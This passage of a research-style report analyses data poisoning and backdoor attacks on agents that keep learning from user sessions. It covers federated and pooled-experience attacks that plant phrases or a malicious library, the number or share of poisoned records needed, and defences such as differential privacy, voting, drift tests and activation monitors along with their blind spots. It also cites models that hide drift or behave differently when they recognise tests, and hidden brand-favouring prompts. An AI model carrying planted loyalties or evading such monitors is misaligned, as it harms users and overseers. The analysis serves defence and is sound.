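Experiments on four real datasets, with 10% of the examples poisoned, followed the same pattern. The model made the fewest mistakes on breast-cancer records, which have nine features, and the most on film reviews, which have 100. On the reviews, the attacker could cause more mistakes than there were poisoned examples if the filter was weak. Two image datasets had even more features, but the number of mistakes on them fell in between, probably because their images were so alike. The most effective filter compared each example with the average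 of its class, along the line joining the two class averages. According to the theory, it could rule out the attack while keeping 70% to 80% of honest examples, but it needed clean data to calculate the averages.

These results cover only logistic regression, but they fit the earlier point that honest data protect an agent least on subjects few users bring up. Honest data also give less protection to values that matter mainly in rare situations.

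### What carries over to a learning agent

The table compares both kinds of system with an agent that a developer trains centrally on users' sessions.

| | Federated learning | Online learning | Learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the attacker submits | Poisoned data on a device, or an altered weight update | Examples, with or without labels | Prompts, reactions, web pages, tool results or bargaining moves |
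| Does the operator see the raw data? | No, and often not the individual updates | Yes | Usually, if users allow it |
| Can the attacker scale up an update? | Yes, unless the server limits its size | Only by choosing larger examples, up to the filter's limit | No, but they can supply more records |
| How many honest sources dilute the attack? | Up to about 100 organisations, or as many as billions of devices | Varies; nine honest examples for each poisoned one in the experiments | Almost none for a private copy, possibly millions for shared weights |
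| Does the attacker see the effect? | Yes, a chosen device receives the weights | Yes, in the theory | Only through the agent's behaviour |
| Is there a correct answer to check against? | Often, but the server can't see the data | Usually | For some tasks, but rarely for values |

Model replacement wouldn't work against a hosted agent, because the developer's own software calculates the update and a customer can't multiply it by 100. The customer is like Bagdasaryan and colleagues' weaker attacker, who could only poison data and needed at least 50 times as many participants on the word task. But poisoned data may be weak in federated learning because many separately trained copies are averaged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that the same attack immediately succeeds in an older form of distributed training that applies each participant's update directly to the shared model. The experiments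 in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor are a better guide to central training, though users control less of the text.

Developers of learning agents can also limit each contributor, by capping how much any one account adds to an update. But in both federated and online learning, a cap on size mainly slows down an attacker who keeps pushing in one direction. With an agent, the attacker must also find that direction without seeing the weights. The rating experiments suggest that this makes the attack much weaker, at least when the attacker wants something the model would never do unprompted.

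Robust averaging also loses much of its value when users differ. If a developer removed every unusual lesson, the agent would learn little from people with unusual work, which is the kind of work that learning on the job is supposed to help with. But unlike a federated server, the developer can usually read the sessions behind a suspicious change, even if they don't reveal anyone's motive.

The labelling result applies least to attacks on values. A program can check a sum, and sometimes a piece of code, but there is no agreed label for how firmly an agent should bargain or when it should refuse a request.

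### Fleets of agents that pool what they learn

Agents that send one another weight updates are doing federated learning, and the attacker's power depends on who runs the training software. If the developer runs it for every agent, a dishonest customer can only poison data. If customers train their agents on their own machines, a dishonest customer can alter an update before sending it, which makes model replacement possible again.

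Oh and Bui (2026) warn in *Silent Failures in Federated Personalization of Foundation Models* that models personalized this way could gradually lose their safety training. Each training round starts from the last round's shared model, so small losses can add up. Averaging and privacy rules also hide what is happening on any one device. Their argument is conceptual, and they report no experiment showing how quickly this would happen.

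Agents can also pool their experience instead of their weights. Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen (2025), in *Hail to the Thief*, tested models that answer questions, share the answers and each train on the whole collection. They used GRPO, which gives each answer in a group of attempts an advantage of

(its reward − the group's average reward) / the group's standard deviation,

and training applies this one number to every word of the answer. The reward depends only on the format and the final result, so training also reinforces a planted phrase in a correct answer, much as it can reinforce an unnecessary leak in a successful session.

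Suppose a group has 12 answers, three of them from an attacker. The attacker's three are correct but contain a planted phrase, and three of the nine honest answers are also correct. The average reward and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so correct answers get an advantage of +1 and wrong ones −1. The attacker supplied a quarter of the answers but half of those that training reinforces. If all 12 were correct, every advantage would be zero and the models would learn nothing from the group, so the attack works best while honest models still get many answers wrong.

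Blagoev and colleagues ran their main tests on models with 1.5 billion parameters, with one malicious participant in four. Within about 40 rounds of training, the honest models included a planted phrase in almost all their answers to maths problems. In another test, they learned to write that 2 + 2 = 5 around 90% of the time when the sum came up. In a third, more than half of their programs loaded a code library that the attacker could later turn against its users. When everyone answered the same questions, the planted phrase stopped spreading once the attacker's share was very small. But when participants each answered their own questions, the false sum spread almost as well at lower shares, because no honest answers competed with the attacker's.

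These attackers wrote whole answers, which an ordinary customer usually can't do. But pooling also lets the honest models run a check that wouldn't work on human users' data. If every participant has the same weights, each can test whether the shared model could plausibly have written the answers it receives. This check blocked the planted phrase and the library but not the false sum, since a small model might make that mistake by itself. A fourth attack taught the models to give needlessly long answers, and the check failed there too because the attacker had taken those answers from the shared model.

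None of these experiments covers an outsider who controls no agents but poisons a web page that many of them read. Every affected agent would send in an honest update of normal size, so a limit on each agent's contribution would not remove any of these updates. Taking the median would discard the poisoned lesson if only a minority of agents had read the page. But it would also discard any useful lesson that only a minority had learned, and sharing such lessons is much of the reason for pooling experience.

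## Defences in the learning loop and their limits

A developer can block an attack at several points before releasing new weights. It can refuse the attacker an account, discard the poisoned records, limit how much any record changes the weights, or catch the damage in tests and restore an older checkpoint. Each measure also blocks some legitimate learning, because an unusual record from a careful user often looks like a planted one.

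### Accounts, source records and filters

Identity checks, such as requiring a payment card or a company contract, make it harder for an attacker to open a hundred accounts. The developer can also wait a few weeks before training on a new account's data. Neither step stops a genuine customer who wants to manipulate the agent, or someone who plants a web page, which requires no account. The agent loses little learning overall, though it learns less from new and anonymous users. There is little evidence on how well such checks work, and the two sides of the dispute over federated learning assumed opposite answers.

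Filtering, caps and repairs all depend on records of where each lesson came from, though the records themselves don't stop an attack. *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring* recommends logging the source, author and age of every document an agent retrieves, along with a hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the text does). The paper reports no test results for this proposal. A learning agent's developer would also have to log which records went into which update and keep them for months, which is a problem if the developer has promised to delete users' data.

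Filters remove crudely poisoned data with little effort, but harmful data can pass a content check, as the number lists in the subliminal learning experiments did. Stricter filters can also discard many clean examples, as one detector did with Boisvert and colleagues' shop data.

### Capping each user's influence

A cap works without anyone having to identify the attacker. The strictest kind comes from differential privacy, which researchers designed to stop a trained model from revealing whose data it learned from. It does this by ensuring that no one person's data matters much, which also limits poisoning. Let D and D′ be two training sets that differ only in one user's records. A training method that includes some randomness is ε-differentially private if, for every possible outcome S,

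P(S | D) ≤ e^ε · P(S | D′).

If training is differentially private for each user with ε = 0.1, one user can multiply the probability of any outcome, such as the new checkpoint skipping competing quotes more than half the time, by at most e^0.1, or about 1.11. Practical methods also allow a tiny extra probability, δ. Each additional user whose records change applies the same factor again, so ten colluding users can multiply the probability by at most e, or about 2.7. *Data Poisoning against Differentially-Private Learners* (Ma, Zhu and Hsu, 2019) proves that an attacker who knows the whole training set and the algorithm, and changes k items, can reduce the model's expected distance from their target by at most a factor of e^(kε).

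Suppose honest training has a 0.1% chance of producing the checkpoint an attacker wants, and the attacker wants to raise this to 50%.

| ε per user | Largest factor, one user | Largest factor, ten users | Colluding users needed, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | 1.11 | 622 |
| 0.1 | 1.11 | 2.7 | 63 |
| 1 | 2.7 | about 22,000 | 7 |
| 8 | about 2,980 | no practical limit | 1 |

In practice the cap applies to accounts, so one person with 63 accounts counts as 63 users, and the guarantee is only as strong as the identity checks. It also weakens as a user contributes to more updates, because privacy losses accumulate (*Differentially Private Subspace Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models*, 2026). By the simplest accounting, a user who contributes to 50 updates at an ε of 0.1 has a total ε of 5, which means their data could make a given outcome up to about 148 times as likely. At Composer's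 pace, 50 updates take ten days. The developer would need to cap what each user contributes over months as well as in each update.

The usual method of differential privacy limits the length of each contribution to C, as a federated server can, then adds random noise proportional to C to the total. One user can move the total by at most C, which the noise obscures. If m users teach the same lesson, their contributions can add up to mC while the noise stays the same, so a widely shared lesson still gets through. The method doesn't distinguish good lessons from bad ones, so a setting that stops ten attackers from teaching the agent to skip a security check also stops ten engineers from teaching it about a rare bug. A smaller ε, the privacy parameter, requires more noise, so more people have to teach a lesson before the agent learns it.

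Strong privacy can greatly reduce a model's performance in ordinary training. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a billion-parameter Google model trained from the start with an ε of at most 2 for each 1,024-token sequence. Google used batches of about 518,000 sequences, because private training needs large batches to perform well, but the model is still only about as capable as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. In *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026), private fine-tuning at an ε of 8 cut a small Llama model's accuracy at judging how two sentences relate from 79.5% to 48.3%. Guessing would score about a third. *Revisiting Privacy, Utility, and Efficiency Trade-offs when Fine-Tuning Large Language Models* (2025) found that noise reduced performance more in larger models.

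Differential privacy may harm reinforcement learning less. In *Reward-Driven Learning under Prompt-Level Differential Privacy*, Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model with an ε of 8. The model kept 85% and 90% of the improvement from non-private training on two mathematics tests, but only 45% on commonsense questions, where it had more left to learn. On one of the mathematics tests, raising the noise to the level for an ε of 1 lowered accuracy by about 0.6 percentage points, compared with the 2.65 points the reward had added.

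That is encouraging for learning, but an ε of 8 guarantees almost nothing against poisoning. Zhao and colleagues also protect each training problem separately, so someone who supplies several problems has more influence. Actual protection may be stronger than the guarantee. Ma and colleagues attacked simple differentially private models and succeeded once they could change enough items, but they did less damage than the theory allows. None of the language-model studies tried to poison a model trained with differential privacy.

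Another kind of cap uses voting. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, divide the training data among many copies of a model, which then vote on each word. A changed example can corrupt only the copy that trained on it. If the winning word leads the next by at least 2k + 1 votes, changing k examples can't alter the result. With 500 copies trained on 100 tool-use examples each, an attacker would typically have to change at least 249 examples, or 0.5% of the data, to force a different valid tool call.

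The 500 copies together chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the untrained model. A single model trained on all 50,000 examples might do better. Running all the copies on one graphics processor also raised the response time from 0.3 to 150 seconds.

Ghitu and Wicker then tried a smaller version with 20 copies against the brand-mention attack from *PoisonBench*, with 10% of the preference data poisoned. The attack's highest success rate fell from 48.9% to 5.7%. With 20 copies, the proof covers at most nine changed examples, so voting evidently helps even against more poisoning than the proof covers. If the developer sent all of an account's records to the same copy, the proof would cover a number of changed accounts instead of examples, but an attacker could again get around it with fake accounts.

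Both kinds of guarantee assume a fixed training set. *Keeping up with dynamic attackers* (2025) develops guarantees against attackers who adapt as the model learns, and applies them to a reward model trained on ratings of answers. That reward model is linear and much simpler than a whole agent.

### Staying close to a trusted model

The developer can also penalise any update that moves the agent too far from a tested checkpoint. Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2025), in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*, add such a penalty to the loss:

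L = L_task + λ · D(θ, θ₀).

D measures how much the word probabilities of the current model θ differ from those of the trusted model θ₀ on the training data, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The trusted model has to stay fixed, or small shifts can add up over many updates.

The penalty was quite effective at preventing emergent misalignment after training on insecure code or on bad legal, medical or security advice. But the model then did poorly on an invented arithmetic task that required it to behave differently from the original. This is a serious drawback for an agent that learns on the job, because a company's conventions often differ from what the original model would do. The protection also seems to depend on keeping the penalty. Kaczér and colleagues cite work in which misalignment spread after only a little training without it.

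Mixing safe examples into the training data interferes less with learning. Randomly chosen examples gave mediocre protection and made the answers less coherent, so the researchers scored each example by

(loss under misaligned models − loss under the aligned model) / loss under the aligned model.

A high score means that misaligned models assign the safe answer a much lower probability than the aligned model does. Training on high-scoring examples, with refusals removed, gave the best overall results. But this method is designed to leave the narrow lesson in place and just stop it from spreading, so a supplier who wants to influence only purchasing decisions might still fully succeed. The penalty, by contrast, also blocked narrow bad behaviour.

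### Measuring changes in disposition

Before release, the developer can test whether the new checkpoint's dispositions have changed. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, set out to measure how small a change such a test can detect. He wrote 30 questions about self-interest, such as whether the model declines access it doesn't need, and 30 about accepting human oversight, each with six wordings. The test also included 35 harmful requests. Each model answered everything twice, and the difference between its two sets of answers showed how much the score varied by chance. On self-interest, 2 of 40 models appeared to have changed, which matches the 5% expected by chance.

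He then trained two models on medical advice with a known proportion of harmful answers. For Qwen3.5-9B, which can reason before it answers, the self-interest test could detect a change of about 3 percentage points 80% of the time. With Qwen's reasoning switched off, or with Llama 3.1 8B, the smallest detectable change was between about 6.5 and 11 points. Halving the detectable change takes four times as many questions. Even in the best case, detecting a rise like the purchasing agent's 0.75 points in one update would take about 480 questions.

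With reasoning on, Qwen trained on data that was 75% harmful gave aligned answers to the self-interest questions only 1.2 points less often than after training on correct advice, which is within the noise. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30.4 points lower. A few hundred tokens of reasoning were enough to hide most of the change, so a developer who tests an agent only with reasoning on could miss what appears when a customer turns reasoning off to save money.

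In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) monitor the model's internal activity instead of its answers. They chose seven traits, including honesty, power-seeking and willingness to accept correction. For each trait, they recorded the original model's activity under instructions that expressed the trait and under instructions that contradicted it. The difference between the two averages gives a direction for that trait. The monitor runs 115 neutral prompts through each new checkpoint and measures how far the average activity has moved along each of the seven directions. A statistical model fitted to earlier training runs uses those seven measurements to predict the rate of misaligned answers, and the monitor raises an alarm if the predicted rate exceeds 6%.

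The monitor missed 4 of 217 dangerous checkpoints (1.8%) and wrongly flagged 5 of 251 safe ones (2.0%) when tested on checkpoints from training data not used to develop it. It usually flagged a problem at the same checkpoint where behaviour changed, so its main advantage over repeated behavioural tests is that it uses fewer resources.

Nearly half of those checkpoints were dangerous, far more than a developer would expect in practice. If one checkpoint in a thousand were dangerous, the same error rates would produce about 20 false alarms for every real one. At Composer's pace, that would mean about one false alarm every ten days. The true rate of false alarms might be lower, because all five came from training runs that later became dangerous.

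The monitor was much less reliable outside the conditions it was calibrated for. It missed over a fifth of dangerous checkpoints when training changed all the model's weights, as Composer's does, instead of a small added set. On a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every dangerous checkpoint before recalibration and 16.4% afterwards. It also failed on models that were already misaligned when training began, which is a particular problem for an agent that keeps learning, because each update starts from the model the last one produced. Nghiem and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning or hidden backdoors.

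*CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) compares the internal activity of a new checkpoint with that of a trusted base model. It uses a sparse autoencoder to separate the difference into features, discards those related to writing style, and scores the checkpoint by the size of what remains. The method requires no labelled examples of harm. In a Qwen model with half a billion parameters, it perfectly separated clean training from training with 1% harmful medical advice. A method based on the model's output detected nothing until the harmful share reached 7.5%. CANARY's alarm threshold should flag less than 2.5% of clean checkpoints.

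CANARY's abstract says that this perfect result at 1% holds across four kinds of model, but the paper's results for the other three are at 5% or 10%. One of those three scored about 0.82, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Scores fell to between 0.82 and 0.86 when training changed only a small set of added weights, a common design for private copies. The largest model tested had 2 billion parameters.

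### Honest changes and recognisable tests

An agent's internal activity changes as it learns, even when the learning is harmless. When Kaplan ran Nghiem and colleagues' code on his own models, training Qwen on correct medical advice did not make its answers more self-interested, but it shifted the model's power-seeking reading by about twice the further shift that harmful content caused. Nghiem and colleagues had better results when they trained models on either safe or dangerous answers to the same questions about extreme sports. In Llama, the safe answers moved the internal activity 72% as far as the dangerous ones, but in a different pattern across the seven traits. The monitor missed 6.2% of dangerous checkpoints and wrongly flagged 0.9% of safe ones.

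Comparing a model with a matched clean run makes harmful change much easier to recognise, but the developer of a live system doesn't have a clean run. Producing one would mean training a second copy without the suspect records, which requires knowing which records are suspect. The comparison also wouldn't reveal the damage that honest data can do, because both versions would share it. After training on correct medical advice, Kaplan's Llama model refused 19 percentage points fewer harmful requests than the original, and Qwen with reasoning off refused 31 points fewer.

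A broad average can also hide a targeted change. In a preliminary run, Qwen's self-interest score fell by about 18 points, but its overall score across seven dispositions did not detectably change. None of these tools measures loyalty to one supplier, so the developer would have to think of testing for it beforehand.

Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. Two judging models rated Kaplan's questions 6 out of 7 on average for how much they looked like test questions. This doesn't seem to have affected his results, since the self-interest questions that looked most like tests showed no less drift than the others, but his models had not been trained to hide anything. He cites one study in which recognising a test had little effect on behaviour and another that trained a model to behave differently when it recognised one. He also cites a case from Anthropic's system card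 for Claude Opus 4.6 in which an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. Drawing test questions unpredictably from real use might help, though Kaplan did not try it.

### Undoing one lesson

Restoring an earlier checkpoint loses whatever the agent has learned since, so the loss grows with every update. If the developer discovers the supplier's campaign after 50 updates, going back to the start loses about ten days of learning, and after 500 updates it loses more than three months. The developer also has to know when the campaign started, and a slow attack may have no obvious beginning.

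Removing only the bad update sounds better. After n updates the weights are

θ_n = θ₀ + u₁ + u₂ + … + u_n,

so the developer could subtract the one that taught the lesson. But every later update was calculated from weights that already included it. Some also used sessions in which the agent was acting on the lesson. Retraining from the checkpoint before the attack, without the supplier's records, solves the first problem but not the second. Honest customers' sessions would still show the agent skipping quotes, so the developer would have to find and rescore those too. Ghitu and Wicker's separate copies would make retraining cheaper, because only the copies that had trained on bad records would need it.

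Parekh tried suppressing the lesson without retraining. He blocked 16 internal features in the small Qwen model trained on 5% harmful advice while it ran. Its rate of harmful answers fell from 70% to 10%, with no loss of fluency. The starting rate of 70% is hard to reconcile with his other tests, where the output-based method found at most 5% harmful answers at the same level of contamination, though the prompts may have differed. The lesson remains in the weights and could return if a later update moves it to other features. Parekh did not test whether the blocking damaged other things the model had learned.

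### Freezing the weights

The developer can avoid most of these problems by keeping the weights fixed and storing lessons in a memory that people can read. Ratings, planted examples and false rewards then can't change the weights, and tests of the released checkpoint don't go out of date with every update. A bad memory entry is also easier to find and delete than a bad change to the weights, and if each customer has a separate memory, the entry affects only that customer.

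This defence may reduce learning surprisingly little, since Mirtaheri and colleagues' agent got most of its improvement from replaying past attempts. However, that agent also checked its work less. The loss in learning would probably be larger for skills that are hard to write down or too numerous to fit in the context.

Kaplan provides some evidence that bad examples in context are less dangerous to an agent's values than bad training data. He put 100 harmful medical answers into the conversation before each question, written as though the original Qwen had given them. With reasoning on, the model's self-interest score stayed within a percentage point of its score after correct examples, and it gave no harmful medical advice. Training on 6,000 harmful answers had lowered the score by 12 points. The comparison is uneven because the training used 60 times as many examples and Kaplan did not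 test the in-context examples with reasoning off. The in-context examples also disrupted the model's work, as it ran out of tokens before answering 46 of 240 medical questions.

Freezing the weights does little to protect the agent's beliefs, because its memory is easy to write to. A false note that a certain supplier always delivers on time will mislead the agent whenever the software retrieves it.

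A developer could combine the two approaches by storing new lessons in memory and training only reviewed ones into the weights, perhaps once a month. An attacker would then have 12 chances a year to influence the weights instead of about 1,750 at Composer's pace, and reviewers would have weeks to look for patterns across accounts. However, the agent would take longer to pick up habits that only training can teach. The review would matter even if the developer never updated the current agent, because a poisoned session left in storage can enter the next model's training data.

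## How easy such attacks would be

The difficulty of an attack depends as much on whose agent it is as on the method. A hundred dishonest sessions would make no visible difference to a popular assistant's training data, but they equal five days' experience for a private agent that has 20 conversations a day. The table compares four kinds of agent. Its entries are judgements based on how such systems work, because nobody has measured most of these factors.

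| | Shared assistant with millions of users | Company's own adapted agent | Personal agent | Trading agent with few partners |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the learning signal | Anyone with an account | Staff, suppliers, and whoever writes the pages and tools it uses | The owner directly, outsiders through what it reads | Every partner, through each offer and refusal |
| Knowledge of the training method | Sometimes public in outline | Mostly limited to insiders | Good if the software is open | Slight, though its prices reveal how it reacts |
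| Volume needed for a general change | Far beyond most attackers | Too much for one employee, possible for a major supplier | A few records a day | A partner's ordinary trade |
| Time between updates | Hours to months | Probably days or weeks | Possibly a few sessions | Possibly a few deals |
| Feedback on progress | Good, since any account can try the new version | Good for staff, patchy for suppliers | Poor for outsiders | Excellent, in the next quote |
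| Risk of being caught | High in bulk, low for a few records | Moderate, because the company knows its staff and suppliers | Low, since few owners test their agents | Low, because refusing an offer is normal |
| Gain to the attacker | Some influence over millions of people | A contract, or the company's data | One person's money or data | A better price on every later deal |

The four cases differ most in how much bad data an attacker would need. In the experiments of Wang and colleagues, bad health advice caused broad misalignment once it made up a quarter of the training data. Tab handles 400 million requests a day, so an attacker would have to add about 133 million a day to reach that share, or a thousand from each of 133,000 accounts. For a company agent with 4,000 sessions a day, the attacker would have to add about 1,330. No single employee could produce that many, but a supplier whose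 ordering site the agent visits in a third of its sessions could exceed that number. For a personal agent with 20 conversations a day, seven bad ones would be enough. A trading agent with four equally active partners already gets a quarter of its training data from each of them.

Frequent updates help an attacker who works by trial and error. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in about a year, while Composer can receive that many in little more than a day. In *Attacks against machine learning* (2018), Google's Elie Bursztein advises developers to give attackers as little feedback as possible and to delay it. Developers can do this with a spam filter's confidence scores, but they can't hide an agent's behaviour from the people who use it. Individual records may also come to matter more. Jackson and colleagues expect Composer to take on longer tasks, so users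 will react less often but to a complete result.

*Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case*, a 2022 study of chatbot trolls, found that judging users by everything they do worked better than judging single examples, because trolls misbehave repeatedly. An attacker can respond by using more accounts and doing less with each. For example, 25 accounts could supply 250 records with only ten from each. Bursztein describes busy black markets in accounts.

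Whether anyone would bother depends on the gain as well as the difficulty. An attack is worth attempting if

p · G > c + q · L,

where p is the chance of success, G the gain, c the cost, q the chance of being caught and L the resulting loss. The buyer in the earlier bargaining example gave up 200 to gain 25 on each later deal. Over a hundred deals the gain is 2,500, so if refusing carries no penalty, the tactic pays when it works more than 8% of the time. Someone who wants to change a shared assistant's general values has far more to gain, but p may be close to zero.

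A trading agent is therefore probably the easiest of the four to change broadly, and a shared assistant the hardest. But volume matters much less for planting a hidden trigger, and the shared assistant becomes a more attractive target for that kind of attack.

### Whether the number or the share of bad examples matters

Souly and colleagues needed about 250 poisoned documents to plant a backdoor in a language model, regardless of how much clean text it was trained on. But in the anomaly detectors that Kloft and Laskov studied, the attacker's share of the data limited how far an attack could go. Both can be true because attacks differ in how often honest data contradicts what they teach, from constantly to hardly ever.

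Suppose that a of the attacker's records contain some cue, such as a phrase or a product name, together with the behaviour the attacker wants. Another n honest records contain the same cue and show normal behaviour. A model that fits the data well will then respond to the cue with the attacker's behaviour at a rate of about

a / (a + n).

The table applies this to 250 bad records among a million honest ones, and then among ten million.

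| What the lesson concerns | Relevant honest records, out of a million | Attacker's rate | Rate with ten times the honest data |
|---|---|---|---|
| A nonsense phrase nobody else uses | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| An obscure product | 50 | 83% | 33% |
| A common subject | 10,000 | 2.4% | 0.25% |
| A disposition that affects every answer | 1,000,000 | 0.025% | 0.0025% |

An attacker needs only enough examples for the model to learn the association with the nonsense phrase, but whether they can change its general disposition depends on their share of all the data.

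Real models don't separate their records this neatly. Honest data without the cue can even strengthen a trigger, as Clarke and colleagues found in both language models and a small image classifier. For the classifier, they added a white patch to 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. When they put the patch on other digits, the classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. After they added 9,000 correctly labelled images without the patch, that rose to 60.5%, even though the poisoned images were now a much smaller share of the data.

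An everyday context can also work as a trigger if the rest of the training data don't cover it. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with harmless answers of a different kind. When standing instructions then set the model up for coding, 22.3% of its answers to the test questions were misaligned when insecure code made up a fifth of the training data, and 25.0% when it made up nine-tenths. For GPT-4.1, the same increase in insecure code raised the rate from 31.2% to 43.3%. A live coding agent would be harder to change this way, because honest programmers would supply a lot of good code in the same context.

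Studies of general damage to a model usually find that the attacker needs to control a substantial share of its training data. *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (2025) reports that GPT-4o became markedly less safe and less accurate once 10% of its fine-tuning data was wrong. That share is lower than Wang and colleagues' threshold, but still far more than a few customers could add to a popular service.

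Attacks that depend mainly on the number of examples include nonsense triggers, lessons about subjects hardly anyone else raises, and special treatment for one named buyer. Such attacks needn't compete with each other. Clarke and colleagues taught one model five backdoors at once, each linking a different name to a different language. Attacks on an agent's general honesty, its readiness to refuse requests, or its firmness with every customer depend mainly on the attacker's share of the examples. Attacks that teach loyalty to a supplier fall in between. The supplier's name can act as a trigger, but honest customers deal with the same supplier, and some will complain.

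The small numbers also depend on the attacker being able to write the training examples, which a user with only a rating button can't do. But an attacker needs less than the formula implies when honest users already favour the change, as they probably did with GPT-4o's flattery.

### What happened to Tay

Microsoft's chatbot Tay is the best-known example of users corrupting an AI system, but it isn't clear how much Tay learned from them. Microsoft released it on Twitter, Kik and GroupMe on 23 March 2016. CNN (2016) described it as a single central program that picked up new language from the people who talked to it. Tay was soon praising Hitler and saying that feminists should die. Microsoft suspended it within 16 hours, after it had posted more than 96,000 tweets, according to the AI Incident Database. In *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016), Microsoft apologised and blamed a coordinated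 attack that had exploited a vulnerability.

Some of Tay's offensive tweets required no learning. Users discovered that if they told it to "repeat after me", it would post whatever they wrote next. CNN reported that others tricked it into agreeing with hateful remarks. A program can do both without changing how it will respond to the next person.

PromptRiskDB, which reproduces a case study from the MITRE ATLAS catalogue of attacks on AI, states that abusive language from users entered the data of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which then repeated such language to innocent users unprompted. An article carried by Zeus News gives two replies about Caitlyn Jenner, one admiring and one insulting, that nobody had asked Tay to repeat. But those replies could have come from the public data Microsoft used to build Tay, and their inconsistency suggests that Tay had no settled view. New America's *The Perfect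 Tweetstorm* similarly argues that Tay made associations between words and had no coherent ideology.

Without Tay's logs, outsiders can't tell how much of its behaviour was learned, so the episode is poor evidence that users can change a system's values. It is good evidence that people will quickly organise to corrupt a public chatbot, even when they have no financial incentive.

### Attacks on other systems that learn from users

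Spammers have attacked a simpler learning system through its feedback buttons. Gmail's spam filter learns partly from users' reports, and Bursztein describes advanced spam groups reporting huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018. The spammers had an obvious profit motive, but Bursztein doesn't say how much any attempt changed the filter. PromptRiskDB describes another case, in which someone submitted many altered copies of one ransomware program to a popular virus-sharing platform. Some copies didn't run but still received the ransomware label. Both targets were classifiers, which sort things into categories and have no goals to choose between.

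A chatbot can improve even when many of its users are hostile. Meta put BlenderBot 3 online in 2022, and Xu, Ju and colleagues classed about 30% of its users as adversarial or abusive in *Improving Open Language Models by Learning from Organic Interactions* (2023). Paid reviewers judged 80.9% of the replies that people liked in hostile conversations to be good, compared with 76.6% of the replies that received no feedback, so even these users' approval was slightly informative. Their complaints were less reliable, since half of the replies they marked as inappropriate were good.

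The researchers used the reviewers' judgements to help sort the data and then trained a new version, which gave good replies 94.4% of the time, up from 85.3%. This is encouraging, but Meta trained the new version separately instead of updating a live model every few hours. Most of the hostile users were probably trying to provoke the chatbot, not to change what it learned. A small group trying to change it would be harder to filter out.

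As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly confirmed a deliberate attack on the weights of a live language-model agent. Reports of poisoning exist, but they are vaguer. The OECD's incident summary *AI Data Poisoning Threatens National Security and Public Safety in China* (2026) describes a covert industry that plants false data and backdoors in large models, but the summary is AI-generated and doesn't identify an agent whose weights anyone changed. Vectra AI, a security company, reports in its guide *Data poisoning* that none of the surveys or analyst sources it checked gave a figure for how often poisoning occurs.

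The lack of confirmed cases is somewhat less reassuring because few agents learn this way and a successful attack would be hard to distinguish from ordinary drift. Even attacks on memory, which are much easier, are fairly new outside research. In November 2026, David Kasabji of the security company Conscia said that researchers were still the main people demonstrating memory poisoning and that attackers weren't using it widely (IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*).

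Some businesses have already tried it, however. IT Pro's *The hidden cost of data poisoning in machine learning* describes a Microsoft study of links in 60 days of email traffic. Microsoft found 50 different prompts, from 31 companies, hidden behind buttons that offered an AI summary. The prompts were designed to make AI assistants remember a brand as trustworthy or recommend it first. Their success varied between assistants, but the companies had the same motive as the supplier who wants a purchasing agent's loyalty.

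### The case that the danger is overstated

An attacker can often get what they want without changing an agent's weights. Schneier, in *Poisoning AI Training Data*, quotes a journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that falsely named him the best hot-dog eater among technology reporters. Within a day, leading chatbots were repeating the claim, most likely because they had looked up the page. Governments and their supporters can do the same on a larger scale. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* describes Pravda, a pro-Russian network of websites that tries to get chatbots to reproduce propaganda, and reports that popular chatbots cite its sites. Publishing a web page therefore looks like a better use of an attacker's effort than a long campaign to retrain an agent.

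The experiments also leave out steps that a real attack would need. Souly and colleagues did not show that a backdoor survives realistic training after the poisoned stage. They add that defenders have an advantage because they can inspect the data and the model after the attacker has chosen the poisoned examples.

These arguments are weaker for agents that learn on the job. If an agent reads a false web page and its developer trains on that session, the page's author may influence the weights without any extra effort, and the effect could remain after the page is gone. The poisoned data would also arrive after the main safety training, so its effect would only have to survive later live updates. Attackers can also see how each checkpoint behaves and adjust the next batch of examples, while a developer who updates every five hours has little time to inspect anything.

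### The case that the danger is understated

Known attacks may be rare because few targets are worth attacking yet. Bursztein observes that new kinds of abuse often surge when they become profitable. When bitcoin rose past $10,000 in 2017, Google saw a wave of attempts to mine it for free on the company's cloud computers, and thousands of people watched tutorials on how to do it. If agents come to make many purchasing decisions, every seller will have a reason to influence them. Some attackers aren't motivated by profit. TechRadar's *Anti-AI activists want to corrupt the data models learn from* reports on a movement that wants to make chatbots useless.

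Attackers may also have an advantage because adding a few hundred malicious documents takes much less work than defending against them, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI*. Souly and colleagues argue that as training sets grow, attackers have more places to insert poison but don't need more of it. An attack might also pass for ordinary bad feedback. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) includes a real conversation in which a user got around a model's safety rules and praised the answers it then gave.

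Attackers with stronger motives won't necessarily have more effect. If thousands of sellers each pushed an agent to favour their own product, their efforts would partly cancel out, at least in its general recommendations. Capping each user's contribution and testing before release, both of which Bursztein recommends for classifiers, should make it much harder to change a shared agent's general behaviour, but not necessarily harder to plant a trigger.

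If attacks became common, a developer could also freeze the agent's weights. Spam filter operators mostly can't freeze their filters, because spammers keep changing their messages.
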